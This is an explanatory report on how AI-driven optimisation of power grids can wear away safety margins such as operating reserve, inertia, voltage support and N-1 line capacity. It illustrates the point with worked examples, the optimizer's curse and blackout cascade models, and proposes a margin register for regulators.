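# Safety margins when AI runs the power grid: which reserves can be cut, and how regulators can protect the rest

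## The spare capacity a power grid holds, and why AI is used to reduce it

A power grid connects generators to customers through lines that store almost no energy, so production has to match consumption at every moment. An organization called the system operator keeps the two in balance. In Texas this is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which balances about 1,250 generating units for more than 27 million customers, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025).

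Every grid also contains a good deal of equipment that is little used on most days. Some power stations run for a few dozen hours a year, and most lines usually carry well below what they could. Slack is capacity, time or redundancy that normal operation leaves unused, whether or not it protects anything. A margin is the slack an operator keeps between the grid's present state and some limit, so that a stated event, such as the failure of a large power station, does not push the grid past that limit. The difficulty with using artificial intelligence (AI) to find savings is that a margin looks exactly like waste on an ordinary day. Better forecasting and control do expose waste, but the same methods can just as easily pick out a margin that nobody has needed lately.

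### How operators keep the grid in balance

A day or more ahead, operators forecast demand, wind and sunshine, and schedule power stations to match. Through the day they adjust output every few minutes to correct forecast errors, and automatic controls on generators and batteries absorb the remaining error within seconds.

Alternating current has a frequency of 50 cycles a second (hertz) in Europe and 60 in North America, and conventional generators spin in step with it. If demand exceeds generation, the difference is drawn from the energy of the spinning generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up. Frequency is almost the same everywhere on a connected grid, so an operator can read the balance of the whole system from one meter. A small drift does no harm, but a large one triggers protective equipment. In Britain, where the normal frequency is 50 hertz,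 relays start disconnecting blocks of customers at 48.8 hertz. At even lower frequencies, generators disconnect themselves to protect their turbines, which reduces supply further.

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through the lines, and it varies from place to place. Operators keep it in range with reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the network without doing any work for customers. Supplying reactive power raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Reactive power doesn't travel well, so it has to be supplied or absorbed near where the voltage needs correcting. When voltage drops, many motors draw more current, which lowers the voltage further and can make it collapse. When voltage rises too high, it damages insulation, and generators disconnect to avoid damage. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS,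 defines grid stability as the ability to keep voltage and frequency within safe limits through sudden changes.

### The kinds of spare capacity, and who sets them

Operating reserve is generation, storage or flexible demand that is available to correct an imbalance between supply and demand within seconds to hours. Inertia is the energy stored in rotating machines. It slows the fall in frequency, which gives the reserve time to act. Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics and supply little inertia unless their owners set them up to imitate it. To control voltage, operators keep generators and other devices able to supply or absorb more reactive power than the grid needs at the time.

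Lines have unused capacity partly because their ratings assume unfavorable weather, and partly because of the N-1 criterion, the rule that the grid must stay within its limits after the loss of any single listed element. Engineers call such a sudden loss a contingency. The reserve margin is the capacity a grid has beyond its forecast peak demand. For example, a grid with 92 gigawatts (GW) of capacity and a forecast peak of 80 GW has a reserve margin of 15%. Spare capacity also includes a second control room, a transformer in storage, and enough staff on shift to run the grid by hand if the software fails.

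These protect against two different problems. Adequacy means having enough capacity to meet peak demand, and security means surviving sudden faults. A grid can have either without the other. On a mild, windy spring night, half a country's power stations may stand idle, so there is more than enough capacity. But few heavy machines are turning, so the loss of one large unit could make the frequency fall faster than the reserve can respond. On the coldest evening of winter, an operator that is short of capacity may switch off customers in rotation to keep its operating reserve intact, which leaves the grid secure but inadequate. Planners judge adequacy with the reserve margin and with loss of load expectation, the expected number of days or hours a year in which supply falls short. Neither can justify a cut in inertia or voltage control, because neither measures what happens in the seconds after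 a fault.

The system operator decides hour by hour how much reserve to hold and how heavily to load each line, within rules that others write. In North America, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves those standards and regulates interstate transmission, while state commissions oversee local utilities and what they charge. National regulators do comparable work in Europe. Where the rules set a method for calculating reserve rather than an amount, a new forecasting model can change the amount without anyone filing for permission.

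### What AI does in grids in 2026

Grid operators use AI mostly for forecasting. Hydro-Québec, the Canadian hydropower utility, has used it every day since 2024 to predict short-term demand, according to Verdict. ERCOT uses two machine-learning tools. One predicts how much energy Texas's batteries hold, and the other predicts how much power its large flexible customers will draw. Each forecasts the next two hours in five-minute steps, and also a day and a week ahead. The main forecast averages seven fairly conventional models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Staff consult the results on an internal web page.

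ERCOT lists other uses only as possibilities. It sets its reserve quantities once a year and acknowledges that a yearly figure could at times understate what reliability requires, so machine learning might be used to forecast the need instead. Machine learning might also correct ERCOT's inertia predictions, or speed up the security calculations, which are now so slow that they limit how many cases staff can study in real time. ERCOT lists the benefits of these ideas as reliability and risk mitigation, and does not mention savings. Using machine learning does not have to lower a margin, since a better estimate of the need can be higher than the current one.

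ISON's *Artificial Intelligence in Power Systems* (2024), the brief from a September 2024 meeting of six system operators, describes a model that sets reserves in the Australian market from weather, time of day, current conditions and past data. The traditional fixed rule covers the loss of two elements, and the model overrides it when it estimates more uncertainty than the rule allows for. As described, the override can only increase the reserve, so a regulator can accept this design far more readily than one that may go below the rule. Britain's operator also has a machine-learning tool for setting reserve.

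Other tools use local weather data to estimate how much power a line can carry, or shorten the queue of projects waiting to connect. PJM, the system operator for a large part of the eastern United States, uses a tool called HyperQ, built with Google's Tapestry project, to check connection applications for gaps such as missing proof that the developer controls the site. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reported in December that ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are working on machine learning for connection planning. For the control room, the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, has built an assistant that interprets alarms and runs on site without a cloud connection. According to *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), such tools are held back because confidentiality agreements restrict access to training data and the models have never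 been exposed to the extreme cases that matter most.

The widest survey of how grid operators use AI dates from 2024 and covers operators in 13 countries. It appears in *AI for energy optimisation* (2025), a chapter by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Only 23% of the operators used AI in real-time operation, while 54% used it to plan grid development and nearly 70% used it to plan the maintenance and operation of equipment. Some avoided AI in real time altogether, or used it only to advise the people on shift. The share using AI in real time has probably risen since, but the official position has barely changed. PJM's chief strategy officer wrote in October 2026, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" (Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*).

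Outside the control room, some software acts without a person approving each adjustment. The IEA's *Impact of AI on energy* (2026) describes software that adjusts heating and cooling equipment in 250,000 buildings across eight European countries in response to market conditions. The report puts the flexible demand this releases at 2 GW, about the output of two large nuclear reactors.

Advising and acting are also harder to separate than those statements suggest. A forecast that feeds a reserve calculation changes the reserve, even if everyone calls it advice. So does a recommendation that a busy operator accepts 99% of the time. The useful category for judging margins is the AI controller, a learned system whose output sets reserves, limits or dispatch (the instructions on how much each plant should produce), either directly or through a person who normally accepts it. By that definition,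 the true share is higher than the surveys imply, though no one knows by how much.

Regulators are beginning to ask utilities how they use AI. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission gave the state's electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file an inventory of every use of AI in their operations, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The order sensibly covers systems that make predictions and recommendations as well as decisions, so a system counts even if a person makes the final decision. The inventories may lack detail. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) believes that few utilities could retrace an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons for them.

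AI adoption remains uneven for practical reasons. In a March 2026 S&P Global survey, energy and utility companies regarded 37% of the AI projects they had begun in the previous year as successfully deployed, and had terminated 34%. The IEA describes most successes so far as individual cases rather than system-wide deployments, and the energy companies it surveyed most often named a lack of digital skills as the greatest barrier. That shortage gives safety margins little lasting protection, because it will ease without settling which margins the grid needs.

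### The case for using more of what is there

Idle capacity is expensive. To hold reserve on a gas-fired plant, an operator runs the plant below full output, where it burns more fuel per unit of electricity, and its minimum output may displace wind or solar power. When a line reaches its limit, the operator has to turn down cheap generation on one side and pay for more expensive generation on the other. This congestion costs more than $20 billion a year in the United States, according to CSIS. Some of that money buys protection, but some is wasted because a fixed line rating assumes hot, still weather even on cold, windy days. The IEA estimates that lines can typically carry 20 to 30% more than their fixed rating for around 90% of the year, and reports that one Pennsylvania utility, PPL, saved $65 million in a year by adjusting the rating of a single line to actual conditions.

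Delay is also a problem. In the United States, the recent median wait between requesting a connection and starting commercial operation is about five years, according to CSIS. Some of the projects in the queue are power stations and batteries that would add to adequacy, so an over-cautious study can leave the grid less protected than a quicker one would. Utilities' financial incentives also explain some of the spare capacity. Many regulated utilities earn an approved return on what they build, and the IEA points out that this gives them reason to prefer new equipment to cheaper software that would do the same job.

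Governments now make this argument too. The European Commission's *Strategic Roadmap for Digitalisation and AI in the Energy Sector* (2026) announces legislation for more efficient use of existing grids, after which national regulators are to set performance indicators for efficient operation. The World Economic Forum reports that the US Department of Energy expects AI to make decisions on grid planning, connection and operation 20 to 100 times faster, and to improve cost and reliability by up to 10%. These figures are targets, and nobody has yet measured whether AI can meet them.

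The IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* estimates that AI could save up to $110 billion a year in power plants by 2035, but none of this depends on holding less operating reserve. According to the full chapter, the savings come from cheaper maintenance, better fuel efficiency and four extra years of service from each plant, in a scenario that assumes the industry overcomes many of today's barriers. The IEA page also credits AI with unlocking up to 175 GW of capacity on existing lines, but the chapter attributes that capacity to weather-adjusted ratings, which do not necessarily rely on AI. An operator's case for carrying more power on a line may therefore be stronger or weaker than its case for the AI included in the proposal.

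### The question for a reviewer

Grid rules often require a generator's electrical rating to be up to 25% above the power of the turbine that drives it, which leaves room for reactive power. Most plants use only a few percentage points of that margin. In its chapter, the IEA suggests that AI tools could assess the surrounding grid's needs in real time and allow a smaller margin in many cases, so that developers could buy smaller, cheaper generators.

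The saving is real, and the extra capacity is seldom used. But the IEA acknowledges that some situations, including grid disturbances, require it, and average use is very little help in judging how much they require. A smaller generator also stays small for decades, while the grid around it changes and the AI's assessment changes with it. Besides a record of how seldom the capacity was used, the reviewer therefore needs the operator to identify the event it was meant to cover and provide evidence that the grid would withstand that event without it.

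## How optimisation uses up a margin

A developer who compares generators on price will buy the smaller one, because the comparison leaves out the grid disturbance that would require the larger one. Margins often disappear this way, without anyone choosing to give them up, and they did so long before AI.

### Slack that has no price

To decide which plants to run, a system operator uses a cost-minimizing program, software that searches for the cheapest set of outputs that satisfies a list of constraints. Take a city that needs 1,000 MW and can draw on two plants. Plant A is far away, can produce up to 1,200 MW and costs $30 per megawatt-hour. Plant B stands next to the city, costs $50, and must produce between 200 and 600 MW whenever it runs. Other plants hold the operating reserve, so it plays no part here. With *a* and *b* for the two outputs, the task is to minimize

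30*a* + 50*b*

subject to *a* + *b* = 1,000, with *a* no greater than 1,200 and *b* either zero or between 200 and 600.

Every megawatt moved from B to A saves $20 an hour, so the cheapest schedule switches B off and costs $30,000 an hour. If staff used to keep B at its minimum output, which cost $34,000 an hour (800 × 30 + 200 × 50), the program shows a saving of $4,000 an hour.

But B also controlled the city's voltage, and A is too far away to take over. The calculation has no term for voltage, so it gives B's contribution no value, however large it is. The same thing happens in larger systems. When costs rise in proportion to output, shifting output to the cheaper plant keeps saving money until a constraint prevents it. The cheapest answer therefore lies at the edge of what the constraints allow, and any margin that no constraint or price protects remains only by chance.

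The operator can fix the program by adding a constraint that B must run whenever the city's demand exceeds 900 MW. The cost returns to $34,000, which shows that the voltage control costs $4,000 an hour. A regulator can then ask whether a device that only controls voltage would do the job for less. The operator could instead add a charge for running without B, and any charge above $4,000 an hour would keep the plant on. Either way, the program provides only what the rule requires, so a required minimum tends to become the amount the operator holds. If B can supply 150 megavars (the unit of reactive power) and the rule requires 100, a cheaper 100-megavar device satisfies the rule and the other 50 megavars are lost.

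Real dispatch programs contain thousands of constraints, but many of these programs use a simplified network model that treats voltage as equal everywhere. Engineers must then add voltage needs by hand, as limits on flows or as lists of plants that must run. A gap in those lists can be serious because runaway voltage can cause a blackout, as it did in Spain and Portugal in April 2025.

Habits are harder to add to the written constraints than known physical needs are. The staff who kept B running may never have recorded why. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed that the criteria people work by are very often implicit in local practice and hard to make explicit (Rasmussen 1997, *Risk management in a dynamic society*). An AI controller that replaces those staff gets the written constraints but not the habit. If its developers train it on the staff's past decisions, it may learn the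 habit, but in any later round of cost-cutting the habit will look like an unexplained expense.

### The optimizer's curse

Giving every margin a number doesn't fully solve the problem, because the numbers are estimates and optimization favors the ones that are too high.

Suppose an operator compares ten possible schedules for tomorrow to find the one with the most headroom, which is the extra output the running plants could still provide. Each schedule actually has 300 MW. A model estimates the headroom of each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 50 MW. The errors average zero, but the operator picks the highest estimate, and the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high. The chosen schedule therefore appears to have about 377 MW (300 + 1.54 × 50) when it has 300. If the grid needs 300 MW and the operator sells the apparent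 surplus of 77 MW, only 223 MW of headroom remains.

Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and proved that it follows from ranking uncertain options by their estimated value. The effect also appears when the program looks for the cheapest schedule that passes a headroom test. Some schedules with slightly too little headroom will pass because their errors are favorable, and these are often cheap, since headroom costs money.

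The overstatement grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a web explainer, quotes a standard AI textbook's figures of 0.85 standard deviations for three options and about two for thirty. In the headroom example, those are roughly 42 and 100 MW. For ten thousand schedules the figure would be about 193 MW, so searching a thousand times as many schedules as the original ten makes the overstatement about two and a half times larger. Many of those schedules would be near-copies with shared errors, which reduces the overstatement.

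That is mildly reassuring about AI, but only if the errors have the same spread everywhere. A wide search through a learned model's outputs can reach conditions that barely occur in the training data, where the errors may be several times larger. The largest overestimates will come from those conditions, and the search will rank them first. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* makes a similar point about very large, sparsely explored sets of choices.

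The curse shrinks as the gap between the options' true values grows, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their simulation after a consultant found an error in it. When the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and still receives 0.54 standard deviations less than estimated. The original paper put this shortfall at 0.22. An operator can therefore choose the right schedule and still overestimate the headroom. Likewise, a vendor who tries forty forecasting models on one year of data can pick the best one and still overstate its accuracy by quoting its result on that data.

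Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the operator knew beforehand. If both distributions are normal, the revised figure is

prior mean + *w* × (estimate − prior mean),

where *w* is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. If true headroom varies between schedules by a standard deviation of 50 MW around 300, as much as the errors do, then *w* is one half and an estimate of 377 MW becomes about 338. If all schedules are really the same, *w* is zero and the answer is 300. The difficulty is that the operator has to know both variances, and for a new AI model the error variance in rare conditions is precisely what nobody knows yet. A cruder remedy needs less knowledge: estimate the winning schedule again, with fresh data or a separate model, and use only the second figure. Nobody selected that schedule for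 its second error, so the second estimate doesn't carry the same bias.

### Quiet years as evidence

If an operator overestimates a margin against rare events by 77 MW, experience will be slow to reveal the mistake and misleading in the meantime.

Suppose an operator holds 1,000 MW of reserve against an event that requires 800 MW and has a 5% chance of happening in any year. The operator cuts the reserve by 10% after each year without the event, so over five such years it falls to 900, 810, 729, 656 and then 590 MW. From the third cut on, the reserve is too small for the event. The chance of five years without the event is 77% (0.95 to the fifth power) whatever the size of the reserve, so the clean record is no evidence either way about whether the cuts were safe. Each cut also looks modest because it is only 10% of the current figure, but after the fifth the reserve is 41% below where it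 started.

Rasmussen described how whole organizations move this way. In his account, daily work has three boundaries: economic failure, an unacceptable workload, and unsafe performance. Managers try to avoid economic failure and staff try to save effort, and both pressures move the work toward the safety boundary. That boundary is hard to locate because, in a system with several layers of protection, the loss of one layer has no visible effect. How close one department is to danger also depends on what other departments have done to their own layers. On a grid, one team might trim the reserve because the lines have room for emergency imports, while another fills the lines because there is plenty of reserve.

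Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. He traced the ship's poor stability to equipment added by the shipyard, overloaded trucks and excess passengers. He traced the unsafe way it left port to berth design, crew working patterns and time pressure. People in different departments and companies had made these choices at different times, each trying to be cost-effective, and none of them could see the combined effect. Rasmussen concluded that if an extra precaution had removed the final trigger, another trigger would very likely have caused the accident later.

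CAIB, the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, found similar reasoning and listed "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices" among the causes. Accident investigations show that drift happens but not how common it is, because they leave out organizations that drifted and stopped in time or never drifted. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation, which confirms that the account is coherent. But the simulation was built from Rasmussen's own concepts, so it adds little evidence about real organizations.

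### Why freed capacity fills up

Drift can also follow from an improvement that was meant to make work safer or easier. *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (Woods, 2002) describes a "law of stretched systems", which holds that people soon exploit any improvement to run the system harder and faster. It quotes a review of the 1991 Gulf War, which found that when equipment was designed to ease the burden on its operators, commanders used it to demand more of them. The claim is too strong as a law about every system, because it rests on observation of particular workplaces and gives no rate at which improvements are used up. On power grids, however, there is an obvious way for this to happen.

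Suppose a congested line has a fixed rating of 1,000 MW, and a new weather-adjusted rating allows 1,250 MW on most days. The dispatch program immediately fills the extra capacity with cheap power. On the first hot, still afternoon the limit drops back to 1,000 MW, and the operator has to replace 250 MW at short notice, which never happened under the fixed rating. The line's unused capacity on cool days had also provided some unplanned protection. An operator can normally restore a reserve within a day, but this is harder if a data center has connected because of the higher rating, since the operator cannot easily disconnect a customer.

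Ren, Dobson and Carreras (2008), in *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages*, compare this with widening a road. Congestion falls if traffic stays the same, but traffic may grow to fill the new lane. They argue that engineers should therefore judge a reliability policy by its effects on both today's grid and the grid that results after years of growth.

Their work is part of a line of research on why large blackouts happen as often as they do. If failures were independent, very large blackouts would be almost impossible. But Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007) report in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* that, in data from North America and several other countries, the probability of a blackout falls with its size only as a power law. Under a power law, each doubling of size divides the probability by the same factor, so large blackouts stay frequent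 enough for their total cost to rival or exceed that of small ones.

They favor an explanation based on cascades, in which one failure shifts load to other equipment and causes more failures. One of their models has 1,000 identical components, each of which passes a small extra load to all the others when it fails. At an average loading of 60%, each failure causes half a further failure on average, and cascades die out. At 80%, each failure causes one more on average, which is the critical point where the average size of a cascade starts to climb steeply. Raising the loading from 80% to 90% would appear in an efficiency report as a modest improvement in utilization, but each failure then causes two more on average, and the chance that all 1,000 components fail is 80%.

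To explain why a real grid would end up near such a point, the researchers built a model called OPA, which Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2004), in *Complex dynamics of blackouts in power transmission systems*, set out in full. OPA works on two timescales:

- Within a day, lines fail at random, the program reschedules generation to suit the remaining lines, and any line that reaches its limit may fail in turn. This repeats until no more lines fail.
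- Over years, demand grows slowly, and after each blackout engineers raise the limits of the lines that failed.

A strong grid has few blackouts and few upgrades, so growing demand uses up its margin. As the grid weakens, blackouts and upgrades become more frequent, and the upgrades restore the margin. The two tendencies balance near the critical point without anyone in the model aiming for it.

Dobson and colleagues describe a version of OPA in which operators prevent further outages as long as fewer than ten lines have overloaded. Small blackouts became rarer, as intended, but once demand and upgrades had settled into a new balance, large blackouts were more common than before. This is the result most relevant to AI, because an AI tool that clears minor overloads would do much the same job as those simulated operators. Its results would look excellent in the first years, before demand and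 upgrades had adjusted.

Ren and colleagues then studied the long-run effects of the N-1 criterion. They compared two policies on a standard 118-node test grid based on part of an old American utility network. Under the N-1 policy, before every simulated cascade, the program tested the ten lines whose loss would be most severe, one at a time, and raised the limit of any line that would overload as a result. Under the other, engineers upgraded lines after they had failed in a blackout. Each run covered 50,000 cascades, and the researchers took their statistics from the last 30,000, after the grid had settled down.

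The N-1 grid had about four times as much line capacity for each megawatt it served, and its lines were on average about 41% less heavily loaded. Yet the distribution of blackout sizes was almost the same under both policies, except that the N-1 grid had fewer small blackouts. Under N-1, 11.4% of the cascades still cut off some customers. Checking fifty lines instead of ten made almost no difference to blackout sizes, while checking only one produced many more small blackouts. So in this model, a strict N-1 rule required much more capacity but protected mainly against small blackouts, and growth brought the grid back to the point where large cascades were possible.

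How far these results apply to real grids is disputed. OPA leaves out voltage, the timing of events, faulty protection equipment and human error. In the N-1 study, engineers could raise the limits of existing lines but not build new ones, and the study tested each policy alone, whereas real planners combine them. The small size of the test grid is less of a concern because Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues tested OPA on a detailed model of the western North American grid in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*.

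A match with blackout statistics would not establish the cause, though. Dobson and colleagues acknowledge that a rival theory predicts similar power laws without any drift, by assuming that engineers distribute limited protective resources as well as they can. They also say that how close real grids are to the balance point is an open question. The model also depends on steady growth in demand, and American demand hardly grew for more than a decade after 2007, until data centers helped it start rising again. The findings are a good reason to ask what will fill the capacity that a proposal frees, but they cannot support a forecast of how often a particular grid will black out.

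### When better information justifies a smaller margin

The strongest objection to this argument is that operators hold margins because they are uncertain, so an operator who knows more can safely hold less. For some margins, the reduction is easy to calculate. Suppose an operator holds reserve only against errors in the wind forecast, and wants enough to cover them in 99% of periods. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 400 MW, the operator needs 2.33 standard deviations, or about 930 MW. If a better forecast reduces the standard deviation to 300 MW, 700 MW gives the same coverage. Customers gain nothing by paying for the other 230 MW, which covered uncertainty that the better forecast has removed.

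Rasmussen supports part of this argument. He thought extra margin often fails to add safety because people adapt to it and use it up. He thought the most promising approach was to make the boundaries of safe operation visible and let people practice near them. He wrote that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding excessive margins that decay unpredictably under pressure. Weather-adjusted line ratings are a good example because they replace an assumed limit with a measured one.

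The objection holds when the margin covers the same uncertainty that the new information reduces. A better wind forecast doesn't change how much power is lost if the largest power station suddenly fails, so it can't justify a smaller reserve against that failure. The forecast also has to improve in the conditions when the reserve is needed. Forecast errors usually have fatter tails than a normal distribution, and a model can cut the typical error by a quarter without reducing the worst 1%, so reviewers need to test a forecast's calibration at the extremes. If the operator chose the model because it did best on one set of data, the evidence should come from other data. The operator also has to keep the information for as long as the margin is smaller. If the forecasting service fails on a stormy night, the uncertainty returns to its earlier level while the reserve is still reduced.

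Even then, the case covers only the first cut. If new demand or another team's savings later use up the remaining margin, the original calculation no longer describes the grid, even if it was accurate when approved.

### What AI changes

Most of these effects come from optimisation itself and don't require AI. Dispatch software from the 1970s would give the same result in the two-plant example, the optimiser's curse also affects a person comparing ten spreadsheets, and people ran the ferry company. A request to cut a margin therefore deserves the same scrutiny whether or not it involves AI.

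One difference is that a learned model can cut the reserve faster. The operator who took 10% off the reserve every year made five decisions in five years, and each left a document that someone could question. A learned model that lowers the reserve by 0.15% a day removes 42% in a year, and no single day's change would attract attention. If engineers retrain the model on recent data, the reduced level also becomes part of its baseline.

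AI also searches more options. In the ideal case, the optimizer's curse grows only slowly as the search widens, but a wider search is more likely to reach the unusual operating states where a model's errors are worst. It can also find slack that people had overlooked for decades, and some of that slack will be real waste.

Opacity may matter most to a regulator. An engineer can read the constraints of a conventional dispatch program and notice that none of them covers voltage. A neural network has no such list, so its operator has to find the gap by experiment, presenting the controller with rare conditions and checking which plants it switches off.

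## Listing each margin and the event it covers

Before anyone can test how a controller behaves in rare conditions, someone has to decide which conditions to try. The best guide is a list of the margins the controller could affect and the events they protect against. Drawing up this list, a margin register, is a reviewer's first task, and it comes before any discussion of savings. Each entry records:

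- the limit the grid must not cross
- the event the margin covers
- its size, in physical units rather than money
- every person, company or program able to reduce it
- whether a written rule requires it, and how much the rule requires
- what else relies on it

The table has three entries for the city supplied by distant Plant A and local Plant B. Suppose the city's only outside supply comes from Plant A over three lines, each rated at 500 MW.

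| | The three lines | Plant B's voltage control | A fixed line rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 500 MW on each line | Lowest safe voltage in the city | Highest safe temperature of the wire |
| Event | Loss of one line | Loss of a line when demand is high | A hot afternoon with little wind |
| Size | 500 MW of unused capacity | 150 megavars | Changes hourly with the weather |
| Who can reduce it | The line owner, by raising ratings; the operator, by shortening its list of events | The dispatch program, by switching B off | The line owner, by changing the weather assumption |
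| Written rule | Yes, the N-1 criterion | No, only staff habit | Only the owner's rating method |
| What else relies on it | The city's supply plan, which counts on imports | The import limit, which assumes that B is running | Nothing on paper, but it absorbs unexpected flows |

Existing studies usually give the limit, the event and the size. The other fields take more work, partly because lists of decision-makers rarely include programs that can shrink a margin. If a rule requires 100 megavars and B can supply 150, the entry needs both figures, because the 50 megavars above the requirement will be cut first.

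An inventory of equipment will miss margins that consist of an assumption or a habit, so it is better to take each limit and ask what keeps the grid within it when something goes wrong. Control-room staff can add to the list the plants they would refuse to switch off, even when they can't point to a rule.

### The N-1 criterion on three lines

Three identical parallel lines, each able to carry 500 MW, share the flow equally. Together they could carry 1,500 MW, but the N-1 criterion requires the grid to stay within its limits after one of them fails. The two surviving lines would then each carry half the total flow, so the operator can allow at most 1,000 MW. The margin is the remaining third of the capacity, which is unused on every normal day.

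Equipment heats up gradually, so it can carry more than its continuous rating for a short time. Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO’s frequency containment provisions*, a study for the British energy regulator Ofgem, gives the example of a line with a separate 20-minute rating. If each of the city's lines could carry 600 MW for 20 minutes, the operator could allow a total of 1,200 MW before a failure, provided it could always reduce the flow to 1,000 MW within 20 minutes afterward. The extra 200 MW depends on the operator's speed, so that speed needs its own entry in the register.

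After the grid survives one failure, it is still exposed to the next. With 1,000 MW on two lines, another failure would put all of it on a line that can carry only 500 MW. The operator therefore has to cut imports to 500 MW and have Plant B supply the rest. Engineers call this sequence of loss, readjustment and further loss N-1-1. If the dispatch program has switched B off and the plant takes four hours to start, then for those four hours the operator must either disconnect 500 MW of customers or leave the city one failure away from a blackout. B needs another entry because it helps the city recover from a failure as well as protecting its voltage.

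To withstand the sudden loss of two lines with no time to readjust, the operator would have to hold imports at 500 MW permanently. At the plants' prices of $30 and $50 per megawatt-hour, that would cost an extra $10,000 an hour, which is why few rules require it everywhere.

Real lines seldom share the flow equally. Suppose one of the three has half the impedance (opposition to current) of the others and so carries half the flow. If it fails, the other two split the flow evenly and the limit is still 1,000 MW. But if either of the others fails, the low-impedance line takes two-thirds of the total, and the limit drops to 750 MW. The worst case here is the loss of a lightly loaded line, so an operator has to run every listed failure through a network model instead of checking only the largest one.

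### Different lists of events in North America, Europe and Britain

N-1 protects against the events on a list, and the lists differ. In North America, NERC's planning standard sorts events into numbered categories. CAISO's *Contingency Category Comparison*, a one-page summary from California's system operator, shows that these categories go beyond single failures to include a fault combined with a stuck circuit breaker, the loss of two circuits on the same towers, and the loss of a generator followed, after readjustment, by another single failure.

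The standard also forbids planners to rely on disconnecting customers in the case that begins with the loss of a generator, but allows it when two lines fail one after the other with readjustment in between. NERC's *Standard TPL-001-4* calls this category "two overlapping singles". NERC's later *TPL-001-5.1* also requires planners to test the grid with known maintenance outages under way, and forbids them to exclude an outage solely because of its duration. These rules govern studies of the future grid. Separate standards govern hour-to-hour operation, and they allow at most 30 minutes to correct a breach that could start a cascade.

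The European Union's System Operation Guideline, a regulation from 2017, requires every operator to list ordinary contingencies, which are losses of a single element. An exceptional contingency is the loss of several elements from a common cause, and operators list it only if its likelihood or impact meets set criteria. Simultaneous losses without a common cause are not listed. The guideline also lets operators depart from N-1 where the consequences would be local, unless national law is stricter. The operators of continental Europe jointly size their fastest reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW.

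Britain calls the listed events secured events. According to Bell, they include the loss of a single circuit, a generating unit, a device that supplies reactive power, or the largest single source or user of power. They also include the loss of both circuits of a double-circuit overhead line, but in that case the British standard allows customers to lose up to 1,500 MW of supply. When weather makes line faults much more likely, the limit falls to 300 MW, provided this does not add significant cost.

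Suppose two of the city's three lines hang from the same towers, and a fault takes out both. In Britain, the standard would allow the whole 1,000 MW city to lose power, as long as the rest of the grid stayed stable and within its frequency limits. North American planners would have to study the fault but could plan to disconnect customers after it. In the EU, the requirement would depend on whether the operator had included the fault in its contingency list. A reviewer who is told that a grid meets N-1 therefore also needs to know which faults are listed, what consequences are tolerated and what starting conditions are assumed.

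### What the criterion leaves out

Most lists exclude simultaneous faults because they are very unlikely, which is true if the faults are independent. If each of two failures has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in a given hour, both will occur in the same hour about once in a million hours. But if the first failure triggers the second 10% of the time, the pair occurs about once in 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often. Bell points out that every event in the past 20 years that made Britain's relays disconnect customers involved linked failures. In one common mechanism, a short circuit briefly lowers the voltage over a wide area, and several generators that should stay connected through the dip disconnect.

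Protection equipment can also fail. A relay that doesn't clear a fault leaves it to slower or more distant equipment, which disconnects more of the grid. Le and Kidney recount in *TPL-001-5.1 P5 Contingencies and Auditor Expectations* that protection systems with a single point of failure caused three significant disturbances in the United States between 2004 and 2008. NERC issued an advisory in 2009 and later added the failure of a relay without a backup to its planning categories. The current standard extends this to other protection components. According to Texas RE (2024), which monitors compliance in Texas, the standard became enforceable in July 2023, and utilities had until July 2025 to plan fixes for the weaknesses they found. The enforceable rule came nineteen years after the first of those disturbances, so an event's absence from the list is weak evidence that it can't happen.

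The main difficulty with voltage is testing for compliance. The British standard forbids unacceptable voltages after a secured event, but it doesn't specify how the operator should check for them. A common method calculates only the steady state the grid would settle into, so it misses a short spike that disconnects generators before the grid settles. When Bell wrote, Britain's technical code for generators had no specific limits on such temporary overvoltages, although the system operator had proposed adding them.

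Some dangerous events involve no broken equipment. When a storm makes many wind turbines shut down to protect themselves, their output falls over minutes rather than all at once, but the total loss may still exhaust the reserve. Thousands of car chargers that respond to the same price can switch on together. Bell also warns that when many batteries and wind farms run similar control software, the same programming error may exist at many sites. The result would be a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent protections at once. A register can reveal this danger by recording when two margins depend on the same software, forecast or communications link.

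### Lists compared with probabilities

In principle, an operator could drop the list and instead add up the risk of every possible disturbance, calculated as its probability times its impact. The main advantage is that this accounts for differences in conditions, such as weather, that a fixed list ignores. Bell cites evidence that overhead-line faults can be 1,000 or even 10,000 times more frequent in adverse weather than in normal conditions.

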